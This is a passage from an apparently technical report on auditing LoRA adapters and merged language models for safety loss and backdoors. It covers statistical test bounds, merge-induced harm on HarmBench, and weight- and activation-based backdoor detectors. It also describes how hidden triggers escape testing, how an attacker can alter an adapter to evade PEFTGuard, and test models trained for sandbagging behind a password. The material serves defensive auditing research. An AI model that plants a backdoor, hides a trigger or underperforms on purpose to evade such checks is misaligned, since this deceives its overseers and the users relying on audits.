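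A test that finds no significant difference does not answer this, because it may have had too few prompts. Suppose the base model answers 700 of 1,000 general questions correctly and the adapted model answers 690. On 55 questions only the base model is right, and on 45 only the adapted model is. The loss is 1.0 point, with a standard error of

√(55 + 45 − 10²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 point

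The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.0. The difference is not significant, but a loss of two or three points would still fit the data.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the models are equivalent. The firm sets a margin, the largest change it would accept, and then tries to show that the true change is smaller. It usually does this by computing a 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies within the margin, which gives a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent. With a margin of two points, the example fails the test because the interval extends to a loss of 2.6 points.

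With 4,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the 90% interval runs from a loss of 0.2 to a loss of 1.8, so the adapter now passes. The loss is also statistically significant, so the test has shown that the adapter does some harm, but within the firm's limit. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) likewise reports the size of a change alongside its p-value.

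The firm has to choose the margin itself, because statistics can't determine it. A difference of two points may be acceptable on trivia but far too large on refusals of dangerous requests. The firm should choose the margin before seeing the results, since it could otherwise pick one the adapter happens to meet.

### How many prompts a low failure rate requires

For serious faults, the firm may want to see no failures at all. If the model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

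(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Prompts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 |
| 330 | about 1 in 110 |
| 1,000 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful instructions, which is a typical size for a safety test. If a model never fails in n prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so a model that passes all 330 could still fail nearly 1% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts with no failures, and at that rate a service with a million requests a day could still fail 100 times a day. A single failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

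The 3/n bound assumes that the grader detects every failure. If a grading model detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the firm writes 300 prompts and rewords each one 100 times, it has 30,000 prompts, but all the versions of one prompt may succeed or fail together. The bound is then 3/300, or 1%. Sampling many answers to one prompt has the same weakness, since it measures only how often the model fails on that prompt.

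The firm also loses the guarantee if it uses the audit prompts to choose a merge coefficient or to decide when to stop training. It has then selected the model for doing well on those prompts, so it needs new ones for the audit.

To measure what the adapter changed, the firm can define a failure as a prompt on which the base model behaves acceptably and the adapted model does not. The same formula then gives an upper bound on how often the adapter introduces a new fault.

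### Inputs the test leaves out

The bound applies only to the kind of prompts that the firm sampled. Suppose the firm has shown a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but 1% of its live requests are of a kind that was missing from the test. The adapter could fail on every one of them, so the guarantee for live traffic is only

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 ≈ 1.01%

More prompts of the original kind would hardly improve this figure. Requests of the missing kind would.

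A backdoor is the extreme case. If its trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test with 30,000 prompts has a 3% chance of including it. If the trigger is a random string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and trying 30,000 of them gives about a one in seven million chance of finding it. The bound of 1 in 10,000 would still be correct for ordinary traffic, but anyone who knows the trigger can type it in every request, and for that person the failure rate could be 100%.

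Accidental triggers are easier to find because they tend to resemble the training data, as the Python-string format did for Dubiński and colleagues' models. The firm should therefore test its coding adapter in the formats engineers use, and include general questions in those formats. This helps with triggers the firm can guess from the adapter's purpose, but not with one that somebody chose to be unguessable.

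### The number of combinations

Testing each adapter alone does not establish how several behave together, because two adapters that each leave a ReLU's output at zero can raise it above zero when combined. Ding (2026) showed in *Colluding LoRA* that adapters that pass safety tests individually can be unsafe together.

With N adapters there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs and 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty subsets. Twenty adapters give 190 pairs and 1,048,575 subsets. A repository of 10,000 adapters gives 49,995,000 pairs, and testing each pair with 30,000 prompts would take about 1.5 trillion in total.

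Even these counts are too low, because they assume every adapter is either absent or at full strength. If the firm also allows half strength, 20 adapters give about 3.5 billion mixtures. A router that chooses adapters for each input can use many of these mixtures.

Testing many combinations also raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so among 190 pairs, as many as nine or ten bounds could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the firm can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/190. The bound for each pair then becomes about 8.2/n, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 82,000 prompts per pair, or 15.7 million in total.

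### Safety after merging

Each published experiment covers only a few combinations. Hammoud and colleagues warned in a 2024 paper, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", that merging can pass on a model's poor safety along with its skills.

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) later measured the effect for several merging methods. They merged safety-trained chat models with models specialised in mathematics or code, using full models rather than LoRA adapters. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that each model complied with. The Breadcrumbs method drops both the largest and the smallest entries of each update.

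| Harmful compliance, % | Llama-3-8B, chat and mathematics | Llama-3-8B, chat and code | Mistral-7B, chat and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 21.50 | 21.50 | 54.75 |
| Specialised model alone | 42.00 | 61.25 | 46.00 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.50 | 38.00 | 55.75 |
| TIES | 35.75 | 45.00 | 62.00 |
| Breadcrumbs | 33.00 | 39.50 | 63.75 |
| LED-Merging | 21.00 | 14.75 | 16.00 |

On Llama, the three older methods gave results between those of the two original models, as expected if merging dilutes the chat model's safety training. On Mistral, TIES and Breadcrumbs were less safe than either original. The HarmBench scores are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 requests and a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance could almost explain the excess for TIES. But TIES also did worse than both originals on a second safety test, SORRY-Bench, scoring 79.8% compared with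 53.1% and 69.6%. Testing the two original models would therefore not have set a limit on how unsafe the merged model could be.

LED-Merging finds the weights most important to each task by multiplying each weight's size by the slope of the loss. It keeps a change only if the weight is important both before and after fine-tuning, and drops changes to weights that are important to several tasks. The merged models complied with fewer harmful requests than either original in all three columns.

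The gain in safety came with a loss in mathematics. On GSM8K, the Mistral merge scored 50.3%, almost the same as the chat model's 50.2%, while the mathematics model scored 75.4%. On Llama, the chat model alone scored 81.1% and its merge with the mathematics model scored 49.9%, so a developer would have done better to keep the chat model. Merging with the code model was more useful, since the merge kept most of the code model's score on one programming test and improved on it in another.

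*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a much better outcome. Across all ten possible pairwise merges of five specialised models, average compliance with harmful requests was almost zero when nobody was trying to get around the refusals. The result may be largely due to the test, AdvBench, which is easier than HarmBench. Ding found that the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with none of the AdvBench requests. On HarmBench, its compliance rate was 5.6% or 26.4%, depending on which classifier judged the answers, while Ma and colleagues measured 21.5%. A firm can therefore compare rates only if the prompts and the judge are the same.

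*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning preserves safety better than fine-tuning alone, while still improving performance on the task. For an adapter, this is equivalent to setting the merge coefficient below 1, so a developer can try it without further training.

The result depends on what the developer merges the model with. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged chat models with the raw language models they came from, and the merged models' scores on a toxicity test fell toward the raw models' level. The paper argues that such a merged model is inherently at least as safe as the raw model. Its measurements are roughly consistent with this, but the Mistral results suggest that a merged model can be less safe than both of its parents.

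Automatic scores can also miss damage. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a small set of harmful answers, from models merged by plain methods, that a toxicity classifier rated below its threshold for refusal. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* tested sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and found that merging could degrade the text even when overall performance appeared to improve. Someone should therefore read a sample of the answers, particularly in fields where errors could cause serious harm. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists preserving safety during merging as an open problem in medicine.

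### Reducing what needs testing

A firm can skip testing combinations it never runs. If its server allows only one adapter per prompt, as vLLM does, 20 adapters need 20 audits. If the firm also offers three merged models, it needs three more audits, each on the exact merged weights it will serve.

The firm can enforce such limits in software by rejecting any combination not on an approved list. Suppose its 20 adapters belong to four teams with five each. If only adapters from the same team may be paired, there are 40 pairs to test instead of 190. The drawback is that an engineer who wants a new combination has to wait for an audit. The operators of a public repository have less control, because users can merge whatever they download.

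Every change then requires another test. Adding a twenty-first adapter creates 20 new pairs, and updating the base model invalidates every earlier result. The firm can record a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) for the base model and each adapter, along with the merge coefficients, the prompt template and the version of the serving software. If any of these differs from the record, the old audit no longer applies.

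A customer who uses a model through someone else's service can't check its files, but change-detection tests can detect some changes without access to them. Chauvin and colleagues used their log-probability test to monitor 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months, at an estimated cost of 14 cents per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1 prices. They found 37 suspected changes. Two providers declined to give details, and two others did not reply. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models, returned log-probabilities.

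Such an alarm shows only that something changed, which could be the hardware, but the customer can use it to decide when to repeat the full audit. The lack of an alarm is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because these tests are most likely to miss changes like a small LoRA update.

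## Inspecting an adapter's weights and activations

Someone who has an adapter's file can look for a backdoor in its weights without guessing the trigger. Adapters suit this inspection because the file contains the whole change to the base model. With a fully fine-tuned model, the inspector first has to obtain the original model and subtract its weights. If the adapter has already been merged into the base model in BF16, rounding may have erased part of that change.

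A person can learn very little from reading an adapter's raw weights, because no single weight means anything by itself. Inspectors instead compute statistics from the weights and use them to train a classifier on adapters they know to be clean or backdoored. They can also run the model with and without the adapter and compare the activations.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe a detector that needs only 20 numbers per adapter. It uses the four matrices of one attention block, called query, key, value and output. For each matrix it takes the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the update BA, which are the strengths of the update's separate directions, and computes five statistics:

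- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)
- the share of the strongest direction, σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)
- the entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of the jth direction
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

The detector computes the singular values of BA without decomposing the full matrix. It factors B into Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ into Q₂R₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ each have perpendicular columns of length 1. The small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ, which is 16 by 16 for a rank-16 adapter, has the same nonzero singular values as BA.

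The share and the entropy measure something that the norm misses. These two invented rank-4 updates have the same norm:

| | Concentrated update | Even update |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 2.18, 2.18, 2.18, 2.18 |
| Norm | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| Share of the strongest direction | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | 1.15 | 1.39 |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to resemble the first column. They reasoned that a backdoor often links a simple trigger to a simple response, so a few directions can encode it and dominate the update.

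A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1 by taking a weighted sum and passing it through an S-shaped function. The researchers fit the regression's weights and chose a threshold using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models with two to three billion weights (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B). They then tested the detector on another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters per model, and it classified all 100 correctly for every model.

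No single statistic distinguished backdoored adapters from clean ones well. The next table gives each statistic's AUC, averaged over the four matrices. AUC is the chance that the statistic ranks a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| AUC of one statistic alone | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
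| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Share of the strongest direction | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the 3/n rule. This matters on a public repository, where most adapters are presumably clean. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 adapters have backdoors and the detector finds them all. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 999 clean adapters, so about nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

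The test adapters were also simpler than most public ones. They appear to modify only the 21st layer, which the detector also inspects. The two classes were much harder to tell apart when the adapter was in an early layer. An ordinary adapter may modify every layer, so an inspector would have to choose which layers to examine or combine the results from all of them.

### Size as a warning sign

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) used a single statistic to separate clean from backdoored adapters. The adapters classified prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model's instructions, and each modified 196 matrices in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. For each matrix, Lelle divided the norm of BA by the square root of its number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry. The statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 values, so it is high when an adapter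 changes some matrices much more than others.

All 30 backdoored adapters scored higher than all four clean ones. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate the two groups perfectly about once in 23,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even though Lelle tried 19 statistics.

The margin was narrow, however. The clean values ran from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and the backdoored ones from 1.062 to 1.119. Lelle describes the gap between the groups as about ten times the spread of the clean values, but by these figures it is about a third of that spread. The threshold is the highest of the four clean values, so a fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a one in five chance of exceeding it and being flagged.

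The result did not carry over to a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B. With 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters, the AUC fell to about 0.65, and no other statistic reached 0.70. The random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. Some of these backdoors hardly worked, which might make them hard to detect. But three that worked 96% of the time on average had values from 5.80 to 6.36 (in units of 10⁻⁵), almost the same range as the clean adapters' 5.78 to 6.32.

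On Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic's AUC was 0.56, while four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. This is weak evidence for those four, because a useless statistic would separate groups this small perfectly one time in ten. About two of 19 could be expected to do so by luck.

Lelle's results also seem to contradict those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who found the norm to be the weakest statistic and concentration one of the strongest. Several of Lelle's measures of concentration were close to chance, but entropy, which also measures concentration, had an AUC of 0.81 over all matrices and 0.92 over those in the feedforward blocks. Entropy was lower in the backdoored adapters, as the other group predicted. The preprint therefore goes too far in calling the idea that backdoors concentrate in a few directions "decisively rejected".

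The choice of clean adapters probably explains much of the disagreement about the norm. Lelle's clean adapters all learned one task from one dataset with the same settings, so their norms were nearly equal and a difference of a few percent stood out. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used clean adapters trained on eight datasets, including mathematics, code and film reviews, and the differences between tasks could easily hide a small difference in norm. Public adapters vary at least as much as the ones in that second group.

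On the small model, the weight statistic flagged six backdoored adapters that Lelle's behavioural test missed. That test put phrases in front of prompts and checked whether the adapter's answers changed. It missed the six when none of the phrases resembled the trigger. On the 7B model, where the weight statistic failed, the behavioural test with its old threshold correctly classified all seven adapters tried, though some of its phrases resembled the trigger.

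### Classifying the whole update

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a neural network on the complete updates instead of summarising them first. Adapters of different ranks have A and B matrices of different shapes, so PEFTGuard multiplies each pair into a full-sized matrix and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, with two attention matrices in each of 32 layers, this gives about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. One layer of the network condenses these numbers, and the rest of the network classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored.

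Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters to train and test the network. In most experiments, they used 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters of one kind and kept a fifth for testing. The network's accuracy was between 98% and 100% for seven base models and five adapter designs. For one set of backdoors, it reached 97% accuracy with only 100 training adapters.

After training on rank-256 adapters, the network also classified 96% to 100% of adapters correctly at ranks from 8 to 2048. Lelle's threshold did not transfer between ranks. The rank-16 threshold flagged all six rank-32 adapters Lelle tested, including the three clean ones, and flagged none at rank 8. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's files and use a separate threshold for each rank, but each threshold requires a new set of clean adapters.

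### Matched training and training length

A detector can perfectly separate backdoored adapters from clean ones using a difference unrelated to backdoors. For example, if the backdoored adapters had trained for longer, it could score 100% by measuring training length.

Lelle comes closest to ruling this out. Both groups trained for 200 steps with the same learning rate and number of examples per step, so training length cannot explain the difference between them.

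A backdoor test based on the norm could still cause errors on other people's adapters. A LoRA update starts at zero, so its norm has to grow as training begins, whatever the data contain. In Lelle's adapters, the backdoor raised the average norm of each type of matrix by only 0.4% to 2.9%. Training a clean adapter for longer, or at a higher learning rate, could well raise the norm by more than that, but Lelle varied neither, so the size of the effect is unknown. Doubling the rank from 16 to 32, a harmless change, raised the test's statistic by about a fifth in clean adapters, while the backdoors raised it by about 4%. Aharon and colleagues used the norm more safely, to reject adapters that had hardly changed the model.

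Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not report training steps or learning rates, so it is unclear whether the clean and backdoored adapters were trained the same way. In describing the test set, they also name the datasets used for the clean adapters but not those that supplied the backdoored adapters' ordinary examples. If those examples came mostly from one dataset, the detector may partly be recognising the dataset. Sun and colleagues controlled for this better by drawing the training data for both kinds of adapter from the same task dataset.

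Earlier work suggests that a backdoor detector's results can depend on how a model was trained. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) tested a detector that classifies an image model from its responses to chosen inputs. When the clean and backdoored models had both finished training with the same settings, the detector gave both high scores and its AUC fell to about 0.5. It seemed to be responding to how well trained a model was. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that the performance of a detector using weight statistics depended heavily on how intensively the backdoored model had been trained. In one comparison, its detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

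Even with perfectly matched training, the detector may be responding to the fact that a backdoored adapter has learned an exception to its task, whether or not that exception is malicious. Suppose the software firm trains its support adapter to produce a standard form whenever a customer types "/refund". This also links a short trigger to a fixed response, so the adapter's weights might look much like those of a backdoored one. Adapters with harmless triggers like this would make a useful control group, but none of the three detectors was tested on one.

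### Backdoors the detector has not seen

Someone inspecting public adapters doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect. The test by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues doesn't cover this situation, because the test adapters had the same two types of trigger as those used to fit the detector. Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard on unfamiliar triggers by training it on one type and applying it to three others, all in adapters that sort news articles by topic.

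| Accuracy, % | Trained on inserted sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on inserted sentence | 98.3 | 50.0 | 61.3 | 50.0 |
| Tested on rare word | 54.3 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Tested on sentence structure | 54.3 | 50.0 | 99.3 | 50.0 |
| Tested on writing style | 64.3 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 |

In 11 of the 12 transfers, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing gives 50%. The AUC was much better, between 0.66 and 0.99, which means the network often ranked backdoored adapters as more suspicious than clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Moving the threshold would require labelled examples of the new backdoor, which the inspector does not have.

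Training on several types of trigger helped. Sun and colleagues trained on three types at once, added a loss that pushes the two classes apart inside the network, and averaged the weights of three trained networks. Accuracy on the fourth, unseen type was 90% to 95%. When the unseen type was sentence structure, accuracy was 91% with both additions, 74% without the extra loss and 68% without the averaging. But the researchers compared these variants on the type of backdoor that was supposed to be unknown, so accuracy on a truly new type may be lower. The clean adapters also all came from the same set of 250, so these tests provide little evidence about false alarms on unfamiliar clean adapters.

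A network trained to detect backdoors in ordinary LoRA adapters also worked well on three related designs. On a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, its AUC was 0.000, meaning it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A network that had learned what backdoors have in common should not reverse the ranking, so this one more likely relied on some by-product of training that is reversed in AdaLoRA.

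These AdaLoRA backdoors worked only 11% of the time, yet a network trained on AdaLoRA adapters identified them perfectly. PEFTGuard can detect that an adapter was trained on tampered data even if the backdoor usually fails. A firm choosing what to download still has good reason to reject such an adapter.

None of the three detectors transfers easily to a new base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fit a separate detector for each model, and PEFTGuard needs a new network whenever the matrices have different dimensions. Someone therefore has to train a set of clean and backdoored adapters for each base model in use.

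Attackers can also change an adapter to avoid detection. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who could train a copy of PEFTGuard and adjust the adapter's weights to evade it. They conclude that evasion considerably damages the adapter, but in one experiment every altered adapter escaped detection and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97%. The triggers still worked 46% of the time on average, which may be enough for an attacker who can repeat a request. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not try to evade their detector, and describe evasion as an open problem.

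Yan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors cannot feasibly be detected. The proof depends on specific assumptions, chiefly that certain cryptographic problems are too hard for the inspector to solve.

### From weights to words

After a warning that an adapter is suspicious, the firm still has to find out what the adapter does. An inspector can sometimes get words directly from the weights. The strongest output direction of an update is a vector, which the model's final matrix can convert into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this direction would promote if it acted directly on the output.

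Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried this on Llama adapters whose backdoor made the model output a word beginning with "HACK". They recorded the rank of any such word among the 20 highest-scoring tokens, or 21 if none appeared. The average rank was exactly 21 for clean adapters. For backdoored adapters, it was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%. The method revealed the strongest backdoors but almost none of the weakest, although the 20-number detector found all of them.

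The researchers knew which word to look for, but an inspector who doesn't would have to notice it in a list of 20 tokens for every matrix examined. The inspector should also read the lowest-scoring tokens, because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, and reversing both the input and output directions leaves the update unchanged. The method suits only backdoors with a fixed response. If a coding adapter inserts a security flaw that depends on the program, there may be no single word to find.

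A more ambitious approach would be to train a language model to take an adapter's weights as input and describe the adapter in a sentence. PEFTGuard already takes the weights as input, but it only classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored. The model would need to learn from many adapters paired with accurate descriptions of their training. Uploaders' own descriptions would probably be a poor source, given the mislabelled adapters on Hugging Face.

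Such a model would also have to handle the fact that different A and B matrices can give the same update, since (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible r by r matrix G. The three detectors avoid this by using the product BA.

### Comparing activations

Activations give an inspector another source of evidence. The inspector runs the same text through the model with and without the adapter and subtracts the vectors at a chosen layer:

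δ(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x)

If the adapter is unmerged, computing δ, the difference in activations with the adapter on and off, takes one copy of the base model and two passes. At the first matrix the adapter modifies, the difference in output is exactly (α/r)BAx. In later layers, δ also includes the effects of that first change on the model's subsequent computation, so it contains information that the adapter's weights alone do not show.

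Averaging δ over many unrelated texts separates what the adapter always adds from what it adds only to certain inputs. Suppose three texts give the differences (2.1, 0.3), (1.9, −0.4) and (2.0, 0.1). Their average is (2.0, 0.0), so the adapter adds about 2 along the first direction for every text, while its effect on the second depends on the text. The inspector can convert the average into tokens with the model's final matrix, or add it to the base model's activations and see what the model writes.

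*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that activation differences contain traces of the training subject even on unrelated text. If this holds for the support adapter, an inspector who ran it on encyclopaedia articles might find signs of orders and refunds in the activations, even though the model's answers looked normal.

A plausible reason for such traces is that narrow training doesn't penalise an adapter for affecting unrelated text. If every training example concerns refunds, a constant push toward refunds reduces the error on all of them. Training on a wide mixture of text would penalise that push on other subjects. The 2025 paper cautions that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistically easy to read, so success on them could overstate how well the method works on an adapter made for a broad job.

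Knowing the subject is also not enough for an audit. Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure coding data contained the same requests, so an auditor could not distinguish the harmful adapter from the harmless one using a trace that only indicated "programming". If the part of a backdoored adapter that responds to the trigger produces nothing on ordinary text, it adds nothing to δ, and averaging over more ordinary text will not reveal it.

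If the trigger is known, activations can show which part of the adapter carries the backdoor. Lelle ran one backdoored adapter on 30 inputs containing the trigger, while replacing the outputs of one type of matrix in four consecutive layers with those from a clean adapter. The backdoor normally worked on 73% of these inputs. Replacing the outputs of the last matrix in the feedforward block, in layers 18 to 21, reduced this to 3%. For the feedforward gate matrix, the lowest rate was 10%. Replacing the attention block's value outputs never reduced it below 47%.

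Ranking the matrices by how much their weights changed gives a different order. On average, backdoors increased the norm of the gate matrices' updates by 2.9%, the most of any type, but increased the norm of the last feedforward matrices' updates by only 1.9%. The experiment compared a single pair of adapters, so other pairs may give a different order, but it shows that the part of an adapter that changed most does not necessarily matter most.

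### Crosscoders

An average difference is a single vector that may combine several unrelated changes. A crosscoder is a small network intended to separate them. It learns a shared dictionary of features for two models. Each feature is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a refusal.

For each token, the crosscoder takes the activations of the base model and the adapted model and computes a list of feature strengths f, most of which are zero. It then reconstructs both sets of activations from the same list:

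h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ and h_adapted ≈ Σⱼ fⱼd′ⱼ

Here dⱼ and d′ⱼ are the directions of feature j in the base model and the adapted model. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty, μ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖), which keeps the number of active features small.

The inspector then compares the lengths of the two directions for each feature. If the lengths are about equal, both models use the feature. If dⱼ is close to zero, the feature seems to be new in the adapted model, and if d′ⱼ is close to zero, the adapter seems to have removed it. To find out what a feature means, the inspector reads the passages where that feature is strongest.

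The penalty can make an old feature look new. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its true length in one model is s. Training the crosscoder sets the learned length d to minimise (s − d)² + μd, so d is s − μ/2, or zero if s is less than μ/2. With μ = 0.4, a feature with a true length of 1 in the adapted model and 0.15 in the base model gets learned lengths of 0.8 and zero. The adapter has strengthened a weak feature, but the feature now looks absent from the base model. An inspector should therefore check an apparently new feature by looking for its direction in the base model's activations.

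A simpler sparse comparison learns a dictionary for the difference δ alone. Features that the adapter leaves unchanged cancel before the dictionary is trained, so the dictionary can be used for what changed. However, a feature of δ does not show whether the adapter created a new feature or only strengthened an existing one.

In 2025, Kassem and colleagues used sparse model comparison to predict the side effects of fine-tuning. This method could help the software firm choose behavioural tests. If a comparison on general text showed that the support adapter had weakened a feature associated with refusals, the firm could write several hundred prompts on which that feature is normally active and measure how often the adapted model complies. The test is necessary because a changed feature does not always change the answer.

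Like averaged differences, a crosscoder depends on the text the inspector runs through the model. It can learn a feature only if some of that text activates the feature, so it would probably learn none for a backdoor with an unguessable trigger. The detectors that use only weights do not have this limitation, but they need examples of similar backdoors to learn from.

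## Training the adapted model to report what changed

An auditor can also ask the adapted model, in plain language, what its training changed. Models seldom give a useful answer unaided, so the auditor can attach an introspection adapter, which is trained to make a model answer such questions, alongside the adapter under audit. Training an introspection adapter requires many models for which the correct answer is already known. Researchers make them by planting a different behaviour in each of many copies of one base model.

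### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version of the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. For each test model, they pick a topic, such as basketball, have a language model write chat answers that keep mentioning it, and train a LoRA adapter Δᵢ on those answers. The correct report yᵢ is the name of the topic. With thousands of such pairs, they train a single introspection adapter A to minimise

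−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q; θ₀ + Δᵢ + A)

where q is the question "What topic were you trained on?" Training changes only A. The question, the base weights θ₀ and A are the same for every test model, so the combined model can give the right answers only by using what Δᵢ contributes.

In the main experiment, every test model had a backdoor that made it mention its topic only when the prompt opened with a secret three-digit code. Otherwise, it answered normally. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters with these backdoors, trained A on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored how similar each reported topic was to the true one, from 1 to 5.

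On Qwen3-4B, the reports averaged 4.76 even though the question never included the code. The same question scored 1.21 without the introspection adapter, and guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The introspection adapter did about as well as a tester who knew the code and put it in front of 20 questions. It also worked when the audited adapters had higher ranks and when the trigger was an invisible character, which was not in its training data. A behavioural test would almost certainly miss these backdoors.

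A second experiment used 8,860 adapters, each trained on 100 invented news stories about one event. The correct report was the headline behind the stories. Goel and colleagues then tried each introspection adapter on the other kind of test model:

| Average score on Qwen3-4B, from 1 to 5 | Hidden topics | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Introspection adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
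| Question asked without an introspection adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each introspection adapter was almost useless outside the kind of change it was trained on. Answer format doesn't explain this, because another language model converted the answers to the right format before scoring. Goel and colleagues blame the small size and narrow range of their training data. This weakness leaves the method of little practical use for auditing a stranger's adapter, because the auditor doesn't know what kind of change to expect.

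The method also failed to recover triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained the introspection adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of five base models, no better than random guessing. They suggest that finding an input that sets off a behaviour may be much harder than describing the behaviour, just as it is easy to see that a program checks a password but hard to work out the password from its hash. A firm could still reject a backdoored adapter without knowing its trigger.

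### Introspection adapters on a larger scale

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a much larger base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and to more varied test models. They made 682 in eight categories:

| Category | Test models | Example of a planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
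| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Harmful behaviour among distractions | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence and also has harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging (deliberately poor performance) | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |

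An introspection adapter could learn to rely on accidental clues in these models. For example, if a model's training answers stated its rule outright, the introspection adapter might learn only to repeat that statement. Shenoy and colleagues therefore rewrote such answers, mixed ordinary chat into several of the training sets, and trained the backdoored models on extra examples in which a wrong trigger led to a normal answer.

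The supervised stage works as in Diff Interpretation Tuning, but with varied questions, such as whether the model has unusual characteristics that appear only for certain prompts. The correct answers are first-person descriptions. After this stage, the model often invents behaviours that sound like those in the training set.

A preference stage is meant to suppress these inventions. Shenoy and colleagues keep 10% of the behaviours out of the supervised stage, have those test models produce reports with the introspection adapter attached, and ask a language model to score each report for accuracy from 1 to 10. They then pair a report y⁺ that scored at least 7 with a report y⁻ that scored at least two points less. They also pair true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method, minimises

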